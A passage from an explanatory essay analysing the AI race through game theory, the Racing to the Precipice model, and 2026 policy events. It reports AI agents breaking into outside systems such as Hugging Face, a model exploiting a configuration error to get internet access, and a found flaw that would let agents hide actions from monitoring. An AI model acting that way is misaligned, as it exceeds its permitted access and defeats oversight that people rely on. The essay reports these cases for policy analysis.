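Arbel and Tokson's other main argument is that leaders speed up followers. Besides DeepSeek's quick answer to o1, they point out that OpenAI used Google's published Transformer to overtake Google. DeepSeek also built some of its smaller reasoning models on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to study DeepSeek's methods in turn. They conclude that moving faster may help competitors advance instead of leaving them behind.

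A leader can pull further ahead of its rival and still face a more capable rival sooner. In the earlier model of a lead, raising the leader's extra progress from 0.6 to 1.2 doublings a year widens the eventual gap from 0.87 to 1.73 doublings. But because the follower copies a share of that larger gap, it also eventually advances 0.6 doublings a year faster than before. The relative gain matters to a company selling chatbots, while the rival's absolute ability may matter more to a government worried about attacks on its hospitals.

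Some technological leads do last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where factories, capital and practical knowledge have kept the leaders ahead. They accept that self-improving AI could produce a durable lead if its gains compounded, but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this.

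### When is speed the best choice?

Grace distinguishes between racing and benefiting from racing. Her example is chess champions who play aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The distinction matters because people use the supposed rewards of racing to justify imposing risks on others and not even trying to negotiate.

In the three tables below, two actors, A and B, each choose to race or to slow down. Each cell lists A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are invented for illustration.

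**The prisoner's dilemma: speed always pays**

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by slowing. A promise to slow down doesn't change this unless something punishes the actor who breaks it.

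Now suppose that racing can cause a disaster that harms everyone, and that the full danger exists as soon as one actor races. Each actor's payoff then falls by 2 points in every cell except the one where both slow.

**The stag hunt: each slows if the other does**

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A now prefers to slow if B slows, because slowing gives it 3 and racing gives it 2. But if B races, A does better by racing too. If p is the chance that B will slow, A expects 4p − 1 from slowing and 2p from racing, so it should slow whenever p is above one half. Both actors can slow without any punishment for racing, but each needs good evidence of what the other is doing.

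If each racer instead adds its own danger, because either could lose control of its AI, everyone loses 4 points when two race. Only the bottom-right cell changes.

**The Trojan horse: winning harms the winner**

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | −2, −2 |

Slowing is now better for A whatever B does. If B races alone, B wins and gets 2, but it would have got 3 by slowing. A loses and gets −1, which is still better than the −2 it would get by racing too. The name comes from Grace, who imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing a rival city pull one in is a poor reason to do the same.

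Nobody knows which table applies. Suppose A thinks it faces the prisoner's dilemma with probability q and the Trojan horse otherwise. Racing gains A 1 point in the first case and loses it 1 point in the second, so A should race only if q is above one half. Hegseth's position implies that q is high. Someone who thinks developers are close to losing control of their systems should put q much lower, so the two can disagree about racing even if both care only about their own country.

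### More teams, more hostility and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how much safety competing teams would give up. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

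Suppose every team's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It does better by overtaking if s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e, so the leader can't raise its safety above Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, it can choose a safety level of 0.5 with the same lead.

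If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level. When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that level is 1/(ne), capped at 1. The table shows the chance of disaster at full enmity (e = 1).

| Number of teams | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in both columns. Public information also raises the risk, because teams that learn they are almost level cut safety sharply. With two teams, halving enmity lowers the risk from 67% to 42% when capabilities are public, and from 50% to zero when they are unknown.

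These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the first team to finish decides everything, that teams understand the risk exactly, and that they can't make agreements. It also assumes that more safety always slows a team down, but a company may have to stop work if its agents keep breaking out of their test environments.

The result about information seems to conflict with the stag hunt, where better information helps both sides slow down, but the two involve different kinds of information. Knowing that a rival is close behind encourages a team to cut corners, while knowing that the rival has slowed makes it safer to do the same. Publishing benchmark scores every week shows teams how close their rivals are, and inspectors inside the companies could confirm whether those rivals have slowed.

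### Other ways to describe the competition

Scharre prefers the term security dilemma. Robert Jervis wrote in 1978 that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, and they respond. This can happen even if neither side wants dominance. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its opponents let machines make decisions alone and the machines were faster, even if their decisions were bad. Each army might automate only to keep up, until wars moved too fast for political leaders to stop them. Automated trading has already caused sudden crashes on stock exchanges, but regulators can halt trading there, and states at war have no such regulator.

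The same pressure can lead armies to test less. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later contributed to a crash that killed 19 people. No foreign rival was about to field a better aircraft of this kind, so a deadline alone can lead developers to skip tests.

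The security dilemma describes the behaviour of the US and Chinese governments fairly well. The United States restricts chip exports to protect itself, China responds by building its own chip industry, and each sees the other's precautions as hostile. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race can create the dilemma, because each side sees the investments the other makes in the name of the race as proof of bad intentions.

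Lewis's description of a business competition fits the companies better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers, staff and investors, and most of the rivals they respond to are American. Business competition also explains deals that an arms race doesn't, such as Anthropic renting a data centre from Elon Musk's company, or OpenAI agreeing to supply models to a coding product owned by Musk's company. Battleship builders in 1910 could sell to foreign navies, but Britain would almost certainly not have leased its best shipyard to Germany.

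Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, describes a contest to adopt technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with many uses shift the balance of power by spreading slowly across a whole economy, and that inventing them first matters less. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more from the industrial changes of that period because it had many ordinary engineers who could put new machines to use. Figures cited by Scharre also show how much adoption matters. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by 7% in Russia, which was slow to industrialise.

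Chinese policy partly follows this logic. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. If Ding is right, a country seven months behind at the frontier could still gain more from AI than the leader by using it better. But his evidence comes from technologies that took decades to spread and never improved themselves. If automated research accelerates for long enough, being first could matter more than it did with electricity.

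### Have the competitors shown that they can slow down?

In 2026 two AI companies paused some of their training, which they shouldn't have been able to do if the race were unavoidable. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and in August OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, announced the same month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

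OpenAI went further in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models, had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, less than two weeks after the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research had separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, though the two groups haven't checked the fixes.

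The pauses caused little competitive disadvantage. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a company that stops completely for two weeks loses about half a point of progress, and the median lead at the top lasts seven weeks. The pauses show that a company will stop when its own systems could harm it, as in the Trojan horse table, but they are poor evidence that it would give up its position for the sake of others.

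Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for something closer to that in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Musk also endorsed the idea. According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Trump rejected it on the grounds that the United States couldn't let China take the lead.

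These replies fit the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma, since rivals said they would welcome a slower pace if it were shared. But a company that expects the government to refuse can endorse a slowdown without expecting to have to slow down. The promise about evaluators is better evidence because keeping it is a burden even if nobody slows down. It would also let rivals know what the others are doing, which a slowdown requires.

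On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vance presented it as an example of working with companies instead of regulating them.

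At a meeting on 3 December, officials and companies set the first deadlines (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*):

- By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

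None of these commitments limits how much compute a company uses or how soon it releases a model. The accord could make the race safer without slowing it, and it binds no Chinese company. Some politicians want much stricter measures. Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, after Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence.

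### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. In September they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments' announcements were nearly identical, except that the U.S. wrote "Super Intelligence" where China wrote "AI".

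The channel needs a lot of preparation before it can work. Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones warrant a call. An obvious candidate is an agent that breaks into websites in the other country. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought September's limited results might already be near the most the two countries could achieve, because China is close enough to the US to believe it can catch up.

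Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). It is unclear whether the formal round promised for that month took place. On 20 November, after Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen, he announced that they had agreed never to let AI start a major military operation without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

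The agreement is unwritten and has no inspections, so it would be easy to break, but it requires little of either side. Neither government wants a machine to start a war on its behalf. The agreement covers accidents and loss of control, where the two countries' interests overlap, and doesn't limit their competition over capability. Bessent said it wouldn't affect the competition for AI supremacy. Four days before he announced it, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on chips and on renting them abroad, in a rule that Bessent's department helped write, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

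Rivals have stopped arms races by agreement before. In 1922 the main naval powers limited their battleships, which were large, expensive and easy to count. Advanced chips, which governments can also count, are the nearest equivalent in AI. But *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not part of the talks when Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in September.
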